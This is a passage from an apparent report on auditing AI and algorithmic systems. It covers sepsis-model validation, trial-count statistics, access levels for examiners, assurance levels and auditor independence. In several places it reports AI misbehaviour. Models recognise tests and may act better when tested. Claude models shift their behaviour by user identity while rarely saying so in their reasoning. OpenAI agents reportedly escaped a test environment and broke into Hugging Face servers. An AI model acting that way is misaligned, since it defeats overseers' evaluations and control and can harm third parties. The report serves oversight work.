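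*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, about 7 per cent. The model's AUROC was 0.63. It missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 per cent, although it raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent.

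The model therefore caught 843 cases. Only about 12 per cent of its alerts concerned a patient with sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case. An alert is most valuable when clinicians have overlooked the patient, but only 183 of the patients the model caught had not received antibiotics in time.

Much of the gap between the two figures came from differences in how Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis and which scores they counted. Epic used its own definition, which identified sepsis from hospitals' billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores that came after a clinician had already acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told the university that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that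 its definition was not the clinically meaningful one.

Epic objected that the team had not calibrated the model to local patients and had defined sepsis differently. A different alert threshold would have changed the number of missed cases and false alarms, but not the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Retraining the model on local data might have changed the AUROC. Michigan's threshold was within the range Epic recommended.

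*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later study at the same hospital, examined 77,582 stays and scored the same model in three ways. It showed how much the timing of predictions can change the result.

| Predictions that count | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
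| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85 per cent of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal definition. A model that uses orders for antibiotics or blood cultures can therefore "predict" sepsis that a doctor already suspects, a problem Kamran and colleagues call label leakage. Early predictions are also harder to make because less data is available. The model did no better than guessing on these predictions, which are the ones that could change a patient's treatment.

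Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports outside validation results from 0.47 to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, researchers who compared more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals linked the variation to the hospitals themselves.

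Epic replaced the model in August 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company began this work in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared, so the study cannot have prompted it. The new version uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that it said did not exist when it built the first model.

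*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the replacement on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. The new model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model at the same sites. Epic reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new model, which is within the measured range, so this time the results supported the developer's claim.

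The alerts were still a burden on staff. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of alerted patients had sepsis. If every alert is counted separately, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that arose within 12 hours. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have caught far fewer cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

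The AUROC also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour of care if no blood count is available, so Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan. The researchers also did not measure whether the model saved lives. In August 2025 the new version was in use at 95 healthcare organisations, but more than 100 still used the old one.

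### How many clean trials are enough

The sepsis model made errors often enough for one hospital to measure them. Other systems fail rarely, and an examiner may run a long test without seeing a failure. The length of the test then limits what the examiner can conclude.

Let p be the chance that the system fails on any one trial. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were so high that this chance fell below 5 per cent, a clean run would be surprising, and the examiner can rule out such a high p with 95 per cent confidence. The highest rate that the clean run leaves open is the one for which

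(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the statistical rule of three, if a system completes n independent trials without a failure, an examiner can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the examiner needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one failure occurs.

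A system that makes a million decisions a month and fails once in every 10,000 will make about 100 errors a month. A test of 1,000 trials would probably miss the problem, because the system has about a 90% chance of completing them all without a failure. Whether 100 errors are tolerable depends on how they affect people, which can range from the nuisance of a misdirected letter to a wrongly cancelled benefit that may leave someone unable to pay the rent.

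Driving makes the arithmetic much harsher, because fatal crashes are very rare per mile. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

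Even this is a best case, because it assumes that no one dies. To estimate the actual death rate to within 20 per cent, a developer would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving alone. They were more hopeful about injuries. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury can support a useful claim.

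Ten years later, the total distance is within reach. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its own analysis, they had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. This is strong evidence on injuries, which are common enough to allow a reliable comparison. But Waymo gathered this evidence while carrying passengers on public roads, so nobody could have used it to decide whether to allow the service to start.

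### When the bound does not apply

The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent, resemble real use and test the same system that people will go on using. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability specialist, made this point about the RAND estimate in a message to a safety engineers' mailing list, which Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He defended the conclusion but noted that it depends on the assumption that neither the car nor the way people use it changes.

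Suppose a benefits system fails on 1 in 100 claims from people with two employers, and such claims are 1 per cent of the total. Its overall failure rate is then 1 in 10,000. If the examiner's test cases include nobody with two employers, the examiner will not find the fault in 30,000 trials, or even in 30 million. The trials also need to be independent. If the examiner makes 30,000 trials by slightly rewording 300 cases, they may provide little more information than 300 trials, for which the bound on the failure rate is 1 per cent.

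Updates also make testing harder, because a new version of the software may fail where the old one worked. Australia's employment department found this when its repairs to the job seekers' system created a new fault. On the strictest reading, each update resets n to zero. An engineer may have good grounds to believe that a small change will not affect most of the system's behaviour, but those grounds come from knowledge of the software, not from the earlier trials. Developers that update every few weeks may never finish a test of 30,000 cases on one version unless they automate it.

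### Why general-purpose agents are harder to test

Every part of this reasoning is harder to apply to AI agents. An examiner can test a sepsis model on a sample of patients because the model always does the same job, but users may ask an agent for almost anything, and nobody has a list of future requests to sample from.

Failure is also harder to define. If a user asks an agent to sort out the month's invoices, there are many acceptable results and many bad ones that no one anticipated. An examiner can still set firm limits, such as a ban on payments without approval, and count how often the agent breaks them. Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake at each step, and the steps are independent, it has an 18 per cent chance of making at least one in a task of 200 steps.

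Small differences in wording can also change the result. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built RealityTest to test whether AI models disclose that they are not human, using questions written by people and placed in realistic scenarios. When asked directly, the 17 text models did so between 8 and 92 per cent of the time. The phrasing of the question explained 26 to 37 per cent of the variation in responses, while the choice of model explained only 10 to 18 per cent. An examiner who used a narrow set of artificial questions could easily misjudge how a model treats real users.

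The model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Researchers from the training programme MATS and the non-profit Apollo Research gave models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could tell almost as well as people, though they suspected tests too often. Recognising a test distorts the results only if it changes the model's behaviour. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, running more trials of the same kind does not help, because they would all overstate how well it behaves in real use.

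### Models that adapt to the user

A model may pick up on who is using it, too. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, published an experiment on this for Transluce, an independent non-profit AI lab. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude models inside Claude Code, a programming tool that shows the model the user's email address. They invented or borrowed 280 identities in four groups of 70:

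- ordinary Americans
- well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers
- unknown people with the same employers as the well-known ones
- celebrities from outside AI

The model received an email address, a folder with the user's name and a short note on the user's profession. It then did four tasks unrelated to the user. It predicted what it would do in an ethical dilemma and how sure it was of acting that way, estimated its chance of solving very hard exam questions, graded other answers from 1 to 10, and responded to requests that might or might not be harmful. Each task used the same set of about 100 items for every identity, so only the apparent user changed.

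On average, the differences were small. Compared with ordinary users, famous AI figures made Claude 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident of solving the hard questions. It graded answers 0.11 points lower. It also more often reasoned before answering, by 4 percentage points in the dilemmas and 10 points on the borderline requests. Unknown people with the same employers also lowered Claude's confidence and grades, but by less.

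Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its own conduct fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the average for ordinary users. The model was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. It was 14 points more likely to do so when the user appeared to be the linguist Emily Bender. Zhong and colleagues found no sign that anyone had asked for special treatment, and they consider the effect an accident of training.

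They repeated part of the experiment on 24 models from six families, using Askell's identity because its effect had been so large. Confidence fell in 22 of them, significantly in 16. In older models, a monitor could sometimes see the cause in the written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30 per cent of its reasoning, and GLM-4.6 in 64 per cent. In the latest Claude and GPT models the figure was below 3 per cent, although their behaviour still shifted. An examiner who searched only the written reasoning would therefore miss most of the effect in these models.

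The evidence is limited, since most of the tasks measured what the model reported about itself or how it graded short texts rather than how well it did important work. The researchers also scaled up only the tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot. Tasks with clear right answers, such as judging whether another model had cheated, tended to show no effect. In the grading task, three of the four detailed marking schemes the researchers gave the model closed the gap between users. More precise criteria may therefore reduce the problem as well as make the result easier to interpret.

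Testing a system under a single identity can mislead an examiner. A well-known safety researcher who logs in under her own name may see more cautious behaviour than the public does. Tests that use made-up names and companies could miss behaviour that appears only with real and powerful users. Examiners can vary the apparent user, as Transluce did, and check whether the results change.

### Testing before release and monitoring in use

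If tests cannot fully imitate real use, examiners can also monitor the system once people depend on it. Monitoring covers the real mix of cases, including ones no tester imagined, and can continue through updates and changing conditions. Waymo repeated its crash comparison after starting airport trips and driving enough miles in Atlanta. Over 5.4 million miles there, it reported 86 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had.

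Monitoring finds a fault only after the system has begun to affect people, so testing before release is the only chance to stop a harmful system before it harms anyone. Testers can also try dangerous situations that no one would create on a public road.

Using a system can also distort the measurements of its accuracy. After a sepsis alert, doctors may order more blood cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so an alert can make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked whether recorded sepsis had become more common after the new model arrived. It had not, which makes a large distortion less likely. They would have preferred to run both models silently, with no alerts to staff, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. For a system that nobody yet depends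 on, a silent trial is a good middle course, because the examiner can compare its outputs with real outcomes before it influences any of them.

Experts disagree about how much to rely on live samples. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, *Scientific American*, September 2026) quotes two of them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, does not trust test environments alone and wants auditors to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on its user study, objects to relying on random samples of interactions for human review because "it doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

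Chiodo's proposal deals with models that recognise a test, provided that they cannot detect the sampling. Steinhardt's objection concerns new abilities and new uses, which no sample of past behaviour contains. This objection matters most where a single failure could be catastrophic, because an examiner cannot wait for the first failure.

Random samples can also miss rare failures. Take again the system that makes a million decisions a month and gets 100 of them wrong. If reviewers check 3,000 decisions at random, there is a 74 per cent chance that they find no errors. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, they would have to check about 30,000, which at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours. Reviewers can find more errors for the same effort by concentrating on complaints, overturned decisions and unusual cases, where errors are more common. But such a selection does not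 give the overall error rate, so an operator that also wants to know that rate has to keep a smaller random sample as well.

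## The records, systems and people an outside examiner must reach

To sample a system's live decisions, an examiner must first get records of them from the operator. To answer other questions, the examiner can query the system, read its logs, run it with its inner workings visible, read the documents behind it, or interview the people who build and run it. Each kind of access reveals only some faults.

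### Querying the system

With black-box access, an examiner sends inputs to the system and sees only the outputs. To test hiring software, for example, the examiner could submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. If the software consistently rates applications with one group of names higher, the examiner has found discrimination without seeing any code.

An examiner can find some serious faults with only black-box access, which means submitting inputs and seeing the outputs. Testing Robodebt with one invented claimant who worked for half the year would have exposed its income averaging. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that audits need at least this level of access. It produces evidence about the actual system, works on any type of model, and lets the examiner test cases that have not yet come up in real use.

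Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, explain why querying a system is not enough. At the time, outside audits of the leading models had mostly relied on queries. Examiners cannot test every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a failure that only an unusual input triggers. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct its system's answers to them without correcting the underlying fault.

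An examiner who can only query a system also cannot tell which part of it produced a response. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. The difference matters because a thief who copied the model would not have to use the filter. Asking the model to explain itself does not solve the problem, because the reasons language models give tend not to match how they reached their answers, as Casper and colleagues note.

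### Reading the logs

Logs are the records a system makes as it runs. An examiner can learn from them what the system did to real people, and how often, whereas queries only show what it does in a test. The live sampling that Maurice Chiodo wants also requires logs. But logs contain only what somebody chose to record, and several companies may have made that choice separately.

Suppose a bank uses a vendor's software to assess loan applications. The software sends each applicant's bank statements to a third company's language model, which estimates the applicant's monthly income. The software turns the estimate into a score, and the bank rejects anyone who scores below 600. A freelance translator earns 2,600 euros a month, but the model misclassifies some of her clients' payments as transfers between her own accounts and estimates 1,400. She scores 580, and the bank rejects her application.

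When she asks why, the bank finds her statements and the score in its records. It can tell her that the score was too low, but not that the software got her income wrong. The vendor knows what instructions it gave the model, but it may not have kept the income estimate. The model's developer may know which version replied, but not that the request concerned a loan. If the vendor has since changed its instructions and the developer has updated the model, running the application again might produce a score of 640, and nobody could tell which change made the difference.

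Such gaps are common, according to Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an analysis for an association of privacy professionals. Companies that connect their software to an outside AI service often log its inputs and outputs but often fail to log the model version, the instructions, the documents the system looked up, the thresholds and any later processing.

To reconstruct the translator's case, an examiner would need each company to record its part under a shared reference number:

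- the exact input, and any documents the system retrieved
- the versions of the model, the instructions and the settings in use at that moment
- intermediate results, such as the income estimate
- the rules and thresholds that turned those results into a decision
- anything a person changed or approved, and the final outcome

For an AI agent, the log should also cover every tool the agent used, the results each tool returned and the permissions the agent had. Ideally, the companies would keep old versions in working order, so that an examiner could rerun a decision and change one thing at a time. Running the translator's application through the old version with the correct income would show whether the mistake was the reason she was refused the loan. The examiner would have to repeat the run several times, because a language model's answers vary even when the input is the same.

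The European Union's AI Act partly addresses this problem. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, a category that includes credit scoring. The operator, which in the example is the bank, must provide the explanation. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help to identify risks and major changes to the system, and allow the developer and the operator to monitor how it works. The Act lists what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. It does not say that a credit-scoring log must include the instructions to the model or an intermediate estimate of income.

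Developers and operators must keep these logs for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise, but only if they control the logs. The bank could therefore comply and still lack the records needed to explain its decision. Six months may also be too short. Under Robodebt, people received questions about earnings from up to five years earlier, and if someone challenges a decision a year later, the logs may be gone. To explain its decisions, an operator needs contracts that require its suppliers to keep the missing records and share them for as long as people can appeal.

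An outsider also needs a way to obtain the logs. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked OpenAI for the logs in an August letter. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained that OpenAI had not released them and had instead referred to its own publications and to outside assessments. A single member of Congress cannot compel a company to produce such records.

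### Looking inside the model

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. When the model processes an input, it calculates further numbers, called activations. An examiner with white-box access can see all the weights and activations and can retrain the model. Grey-box access covers only part of this information, such as the probability that the model assigned to each word.

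White-box access makes it easier to find inputs that cause failures, because an examiner can calculate how to change an input to bring the model closer to failing. Retraining the model can also reveal abilities that the developer has suppressed but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

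Internals can also provide evidence that a fault is absent, which is hard to get from queries. Suppose an examiner worries that a model flatters its users' political views. Instead of only collecting answers and looking for flattery, an examiner with access to the activations can test whether they contain any information about the user's politics. If they do not, the model has nothing to base the flattery on. The same approach might help with the Claude models that changed their behaviour for particular users while rarely mentioning those users in their written reasoning.

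These methods are still imperfect, and until recently there was little evidence on how much each extra degree of access helps. In November 2026, Goyal, Cen and Ho measured this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job, and varied three resources: access, from the model's final output alone to the activations in its deepest layers; data, meaning the number of queries or transcripts; and computing power, meaning the size of the probe. They ran each combination 64 times on three tasks.

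In the first task, the probe estimated how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models for this. With the larger probes, increasing the queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, while adding the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising because the gap, like the impact ratio in hiring audits, is a property of the outputs. An examiner who only wants to measure such a gap can gain more from extra queries than from the model's internals.

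The second task tested whether the probe could detect a developer who, for some queries, secretly returned the model's response to a different input. With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the probe did no better than guessing (an AUROC of 0.5), however much data it had. With the model's raw score and all its layers, the AUROC rose to about 0.69 on average. The probe therefore needed access to the model's internals, but was still far from reliable with it.

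The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. On average, a probe given 100 transcripts and one layer of activations scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by a probe given 3,000 transcripts and no activations. A probe given both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less.

However, the probes had learned from models instructed to lie, and they did much worse on other kinds of lies. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Two of the probes performed close to chance on lies in which models changed their answer because the question put them under pressure. More data and deeper access sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probes learned peculiarities of their training examples. A lie detector that scores well on examples chosen by a developer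 may therefore be of little use on the lies an examiner most wants to find.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit, since more of one can sometimes make up for less of another. They acknowledge that three tasks cannot represent all audits. Two of the tasks used tiny models with five inputs, and the probes were trained on thousands of examples with known answers, which a real examiner would rarely have. The lie-detection results are the most relevant to current AI systems, but they also come from benchmark data rather than real use.

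### Training data and design documents

Even an examiner who can see every weight may not know why a developer built a system as it did. Casper and colleagues call access to the surrounding material "outside-the-box" access. This material includes code, training data, design documents, details of how people use the system and internal test results.

This material can help an examiner trace a fault to its source. If the people who rated a model's answers all came from one country, for instance, the model may have picked up their assumptions. Researchers searching widely used training datasets have found hateful and sexual material and images of child abuse that earlier users had overlooked. Internal test results can also save an examiner effort by showing what the developer has already checked and what it has left out.

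Documents are also the best evidence of what an organisation knew. The 2014 legal advice on Robodebt showed that officials had been warned, which no test of the software could have shown. But a document may describe a procedure that nobody follows, and an organisation can choose which documents to hand over, as Australia's Department of Social Services did with the Ombudsman. Some decisions leave no document, as the Ombudsman found when it asked Services Australia about the benefit cancellations.

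### How much confidence each level of access supports

A reader who learns that a company passed an audit cannot tell whether the examiners spent three weeks sending queries or a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear for audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

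| Level | What the examiner gets | What the audit can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions of one system, with some safety filters on or off. Some internal documents and interviews with key staff. | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out. Glaring gaps between policies and documents. | Practice that differs from the documents. Undisclosed systems. Any deliberate concealment. |
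| AAL-2, moderate | Several months. A partial view of internals, samples of training logs, internal safety documents and interviews across departments. | Careless safety work. Selective reporting of good test results. | Problems in areas the examiner did not sample. Sophisticated fraud. |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to all models and authority to examine any process or decision. | Most concealment. Large training runs that the company did not disclose. | Collusion between several parties. Tampering with the monitoring equipment or hardware. |
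| AAL-4, very high | Permanent monitoring by several independent teams, with checks on hardware and inspections without warning. | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs. | Entirely new methods of evasion. |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. When they wrote in January 2026, a few assessments had reached AAL-1, and they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become possible during 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

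Many of the report's contributors work for organisations that carry out or promote AI audits, so they have an interest in demand for them. But they are frank about the limits of the lower levels. At AAL-1, examiners mostly take the company's statements at face value, much as the Ombudsman did in the first Robodebt investigation. Even an AAL-2 examination depends on the company not actively deceiving the examiner. Examinations at the levels the report recommends today can therefore catch mistakes and carelessness, but offer little protection against a company that sets out to cheat.

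Brundage and colleagues also want examiners to assess the whole company rather than one model, because a correct finding about one model can give a false picture of the risk. The company may give its own staff a less restricted version of its public chatbot. It may add a tool or loosen a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm as part of an agent that carries out many steps. Strong safeguards on the public product are of little use if the weights are stored on a poorly secured server, since someone could steal them and run the model without any safeguards.

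For this reason, they ask examiners to look at the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Records of computing use can reveal a large training run that nobody mentioned. Records of decisions can show whether anyone had the power to delay a release and ever used it. The same reasoning applies to much simpler systems. Testing the software alone would not have uncovered the misunderstanding between policy staff and lawyers behind Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations.

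### Staff as a source of evidence

Interviews can show whether people follow the written rules. A safety policy may require a senior manager to review every release, while the engineers know that the manager signs the form without reading it. Staff can also tell an examiner which documents to ask for. In the Robodebt investigation, the lawyers and officials who wrote the 2014 documents could have told the Ombudsman's staff what was missing.

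Interviews are not always reliable, because people forget, defend their own work or say what their managers want. An examiner can reduce these problems by choosing whom to interview, speaking to people in different departments and comparing their accounts with the records. These steps don't help much, however, if employees fear for their jobs.

In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), they asked the companies not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. About half of the signatories withheld their names.

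California has since given some of these employees legal protection. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the act. The act covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act. It does not list private examiners, so an employee who reports to an outside auditor may have no protection under this law.

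The risk became the subject of a public dispute in October 2026, when news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and that OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently.

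The two sides disagree about whether contact with METR played any part. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the other two gave different accounts. Wang said that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting work and its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believed that the company had dismissed all three for putting safety before its near-term interests.

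OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it did not describe the violations or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said they had acted within the company's working norms of the time. They denied leaking information to the press about how well OpenAI could monitor its latest models. They also feared OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access or ending its work with METR.

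The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not published the violations it alleges, and Korbak's account of the conversation rests on his word. Even if he is right, contact with METR would explain only one of the three dismissals. A company may also have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even someone who works on safety.

The effect on future audits depends less on who is right than on what the remaining staff believe. If they cannot tell which conversations with an examiner are safe, the cautious ones will say as little as possible. Korbak and colleagues asked for well-defined internal procedures for work with outside experts. A developer and an examiner could agree in writing, before an audit starts, what staff may share and who decides in doubtful cases. Both sides would gain, because the company could then point to a specific rule if an employee broke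 it. Brundage and colleagues also propose protected channels for employees to report to examiners, and rewards for those who reveal what a company has concealed.

### Secrecy and how to protect it

Developers have real reasons to limit access. A competitor could profit from their training methods, logs contain users' private conversations, and stolen weights could help criminals or hostile states. An examiner who works for several developers might also carry ideas from one to another.

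Refusing deeper access does not remove these dangers. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used ordinary query access to extract training data and imitate leading models. Developers also trust their own employees with secrets, many of whom later join competitors. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may therefore be a greater risk than auditors, who work under confidentiality agreements and can face legal penalties for a leak.

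Other industries let outsiders see very sensitive material under controlled conditions. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. When one company considers buying another, a separate team may study the confidential files in a secure room and share only its conclusions. An AI developer can invite examiners to its offices, give them monitored computers and keep the weights on its own servers. It can also let them run their analyses remotely without copying the model. Under either method, some calculations on a model's internals reveal enough to reconstruct its weights, so Casper and colleagues want a procedure for settling disputes about particular requests.

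Privacy is harder to protect in an audit of individual decisions. If the operator removes all personal details from its logs, the examiner may be unable to match a complaint to a decision. Alternatively, the examiner can write tests using a mock version of the model and data, and the developer can run them on the real ones. This keeps the data private, but the examiner has to trust the developer to run the tests honestly. Goyal and colleagues' second task shows how hard it is to catch a false result from outputs alone.

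Secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a computer chip, may let an examiner test a model without seeing it and without revealing the test to the developer. The non-profit OpenMined has tried its software for this purpose with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but so far only on small systems that are not in public use.

A developer may also want to remove secrets from the published report. Brundage and colleagues accept redacted public versions if the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, receives the full text. OpenAI had the right to cut any non-public information from METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, a right that could cover almost everything METR learned inside the company. A narrower agreement would allow cuts only for listed reasons, such as personal data or an unrepaired security flaw, and would require the developer to mark each cut.

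Researchers who have no agreement with a developer may breach its terms of service by looking for dangerous behaviour in a public model, and the developer could close their accounts or sue them. Brundage and colleagues recommend a "safe harbour", a legal promise to protect people who test systems in good faith. They would limit it to those who follow established good practice, so that people cannot use research as an excuse for causing harm.

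If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want examiners to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors may when a client withholds evidence. Casper and colleagues ask examiners to state in every audit report what access they had. A customer or regulator could then see whether the examiners had checked a claim themselves or taken the company's word for it.

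## What makes an examiner independent

An examiner with good access may still have reasons not to report what it finds. The organisation being examined often chooses the examiner, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. A firm known for strict reports risks losing clients to more lenient competitors. Even if nobody asks for a false report, the examiner can favour the client by giving it the benefit of every doubt.

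### The Gujarat experiment

The clearest evidence of how much this conflict of interest matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the more polluting factories must submit a pollution audit every year. The auditors are state-licensed private firms, and each factory picked and paid its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

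The two-year experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for the new arrangement, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new arrangement changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool and no money from the factory.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
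- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

The engineers also took measurements at factories under the old arrangement. The auditors there reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust in the air, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. The auditors' figures bunched just below the legal limit, whereas honest errors would have fallen on both sides of the true value.

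Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Even auditors who worked under both arrangements at once reported more honestly under the new incentives. The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, mainly because the worst polluters cut back.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without the engineers' visits, or the other way round.

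### What carries over to AI

A regulator could assign auditors to makers of hiring software much as the researchers assigned them to factories, if there are enough competent auditors. There may be enough for simple audits, such as calculating an impact ratio. But few organisations can test the most capable general-purpose models, and choosing randomly among three organisations would make little difference.

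Back-checking is harder to transfer to AI. In Gujarat, the law set a limit for each pollutant, and a second team could measure the same chimney soon afterwards. Some AI measurements can be checked in a similar way, because a second examiner with the same logs and software version can recalculate an impact ratio or rerun a fixed set of cases. But Epic and the University of Michigan reached very different scores for the same sepsis model because they defined sepsis differently, and neither was cheating. For a question such as whether an AI agent respects its user's wishes, there is no agreed measure, so a disagreement between two examiners does not show that one of them was dishonest.

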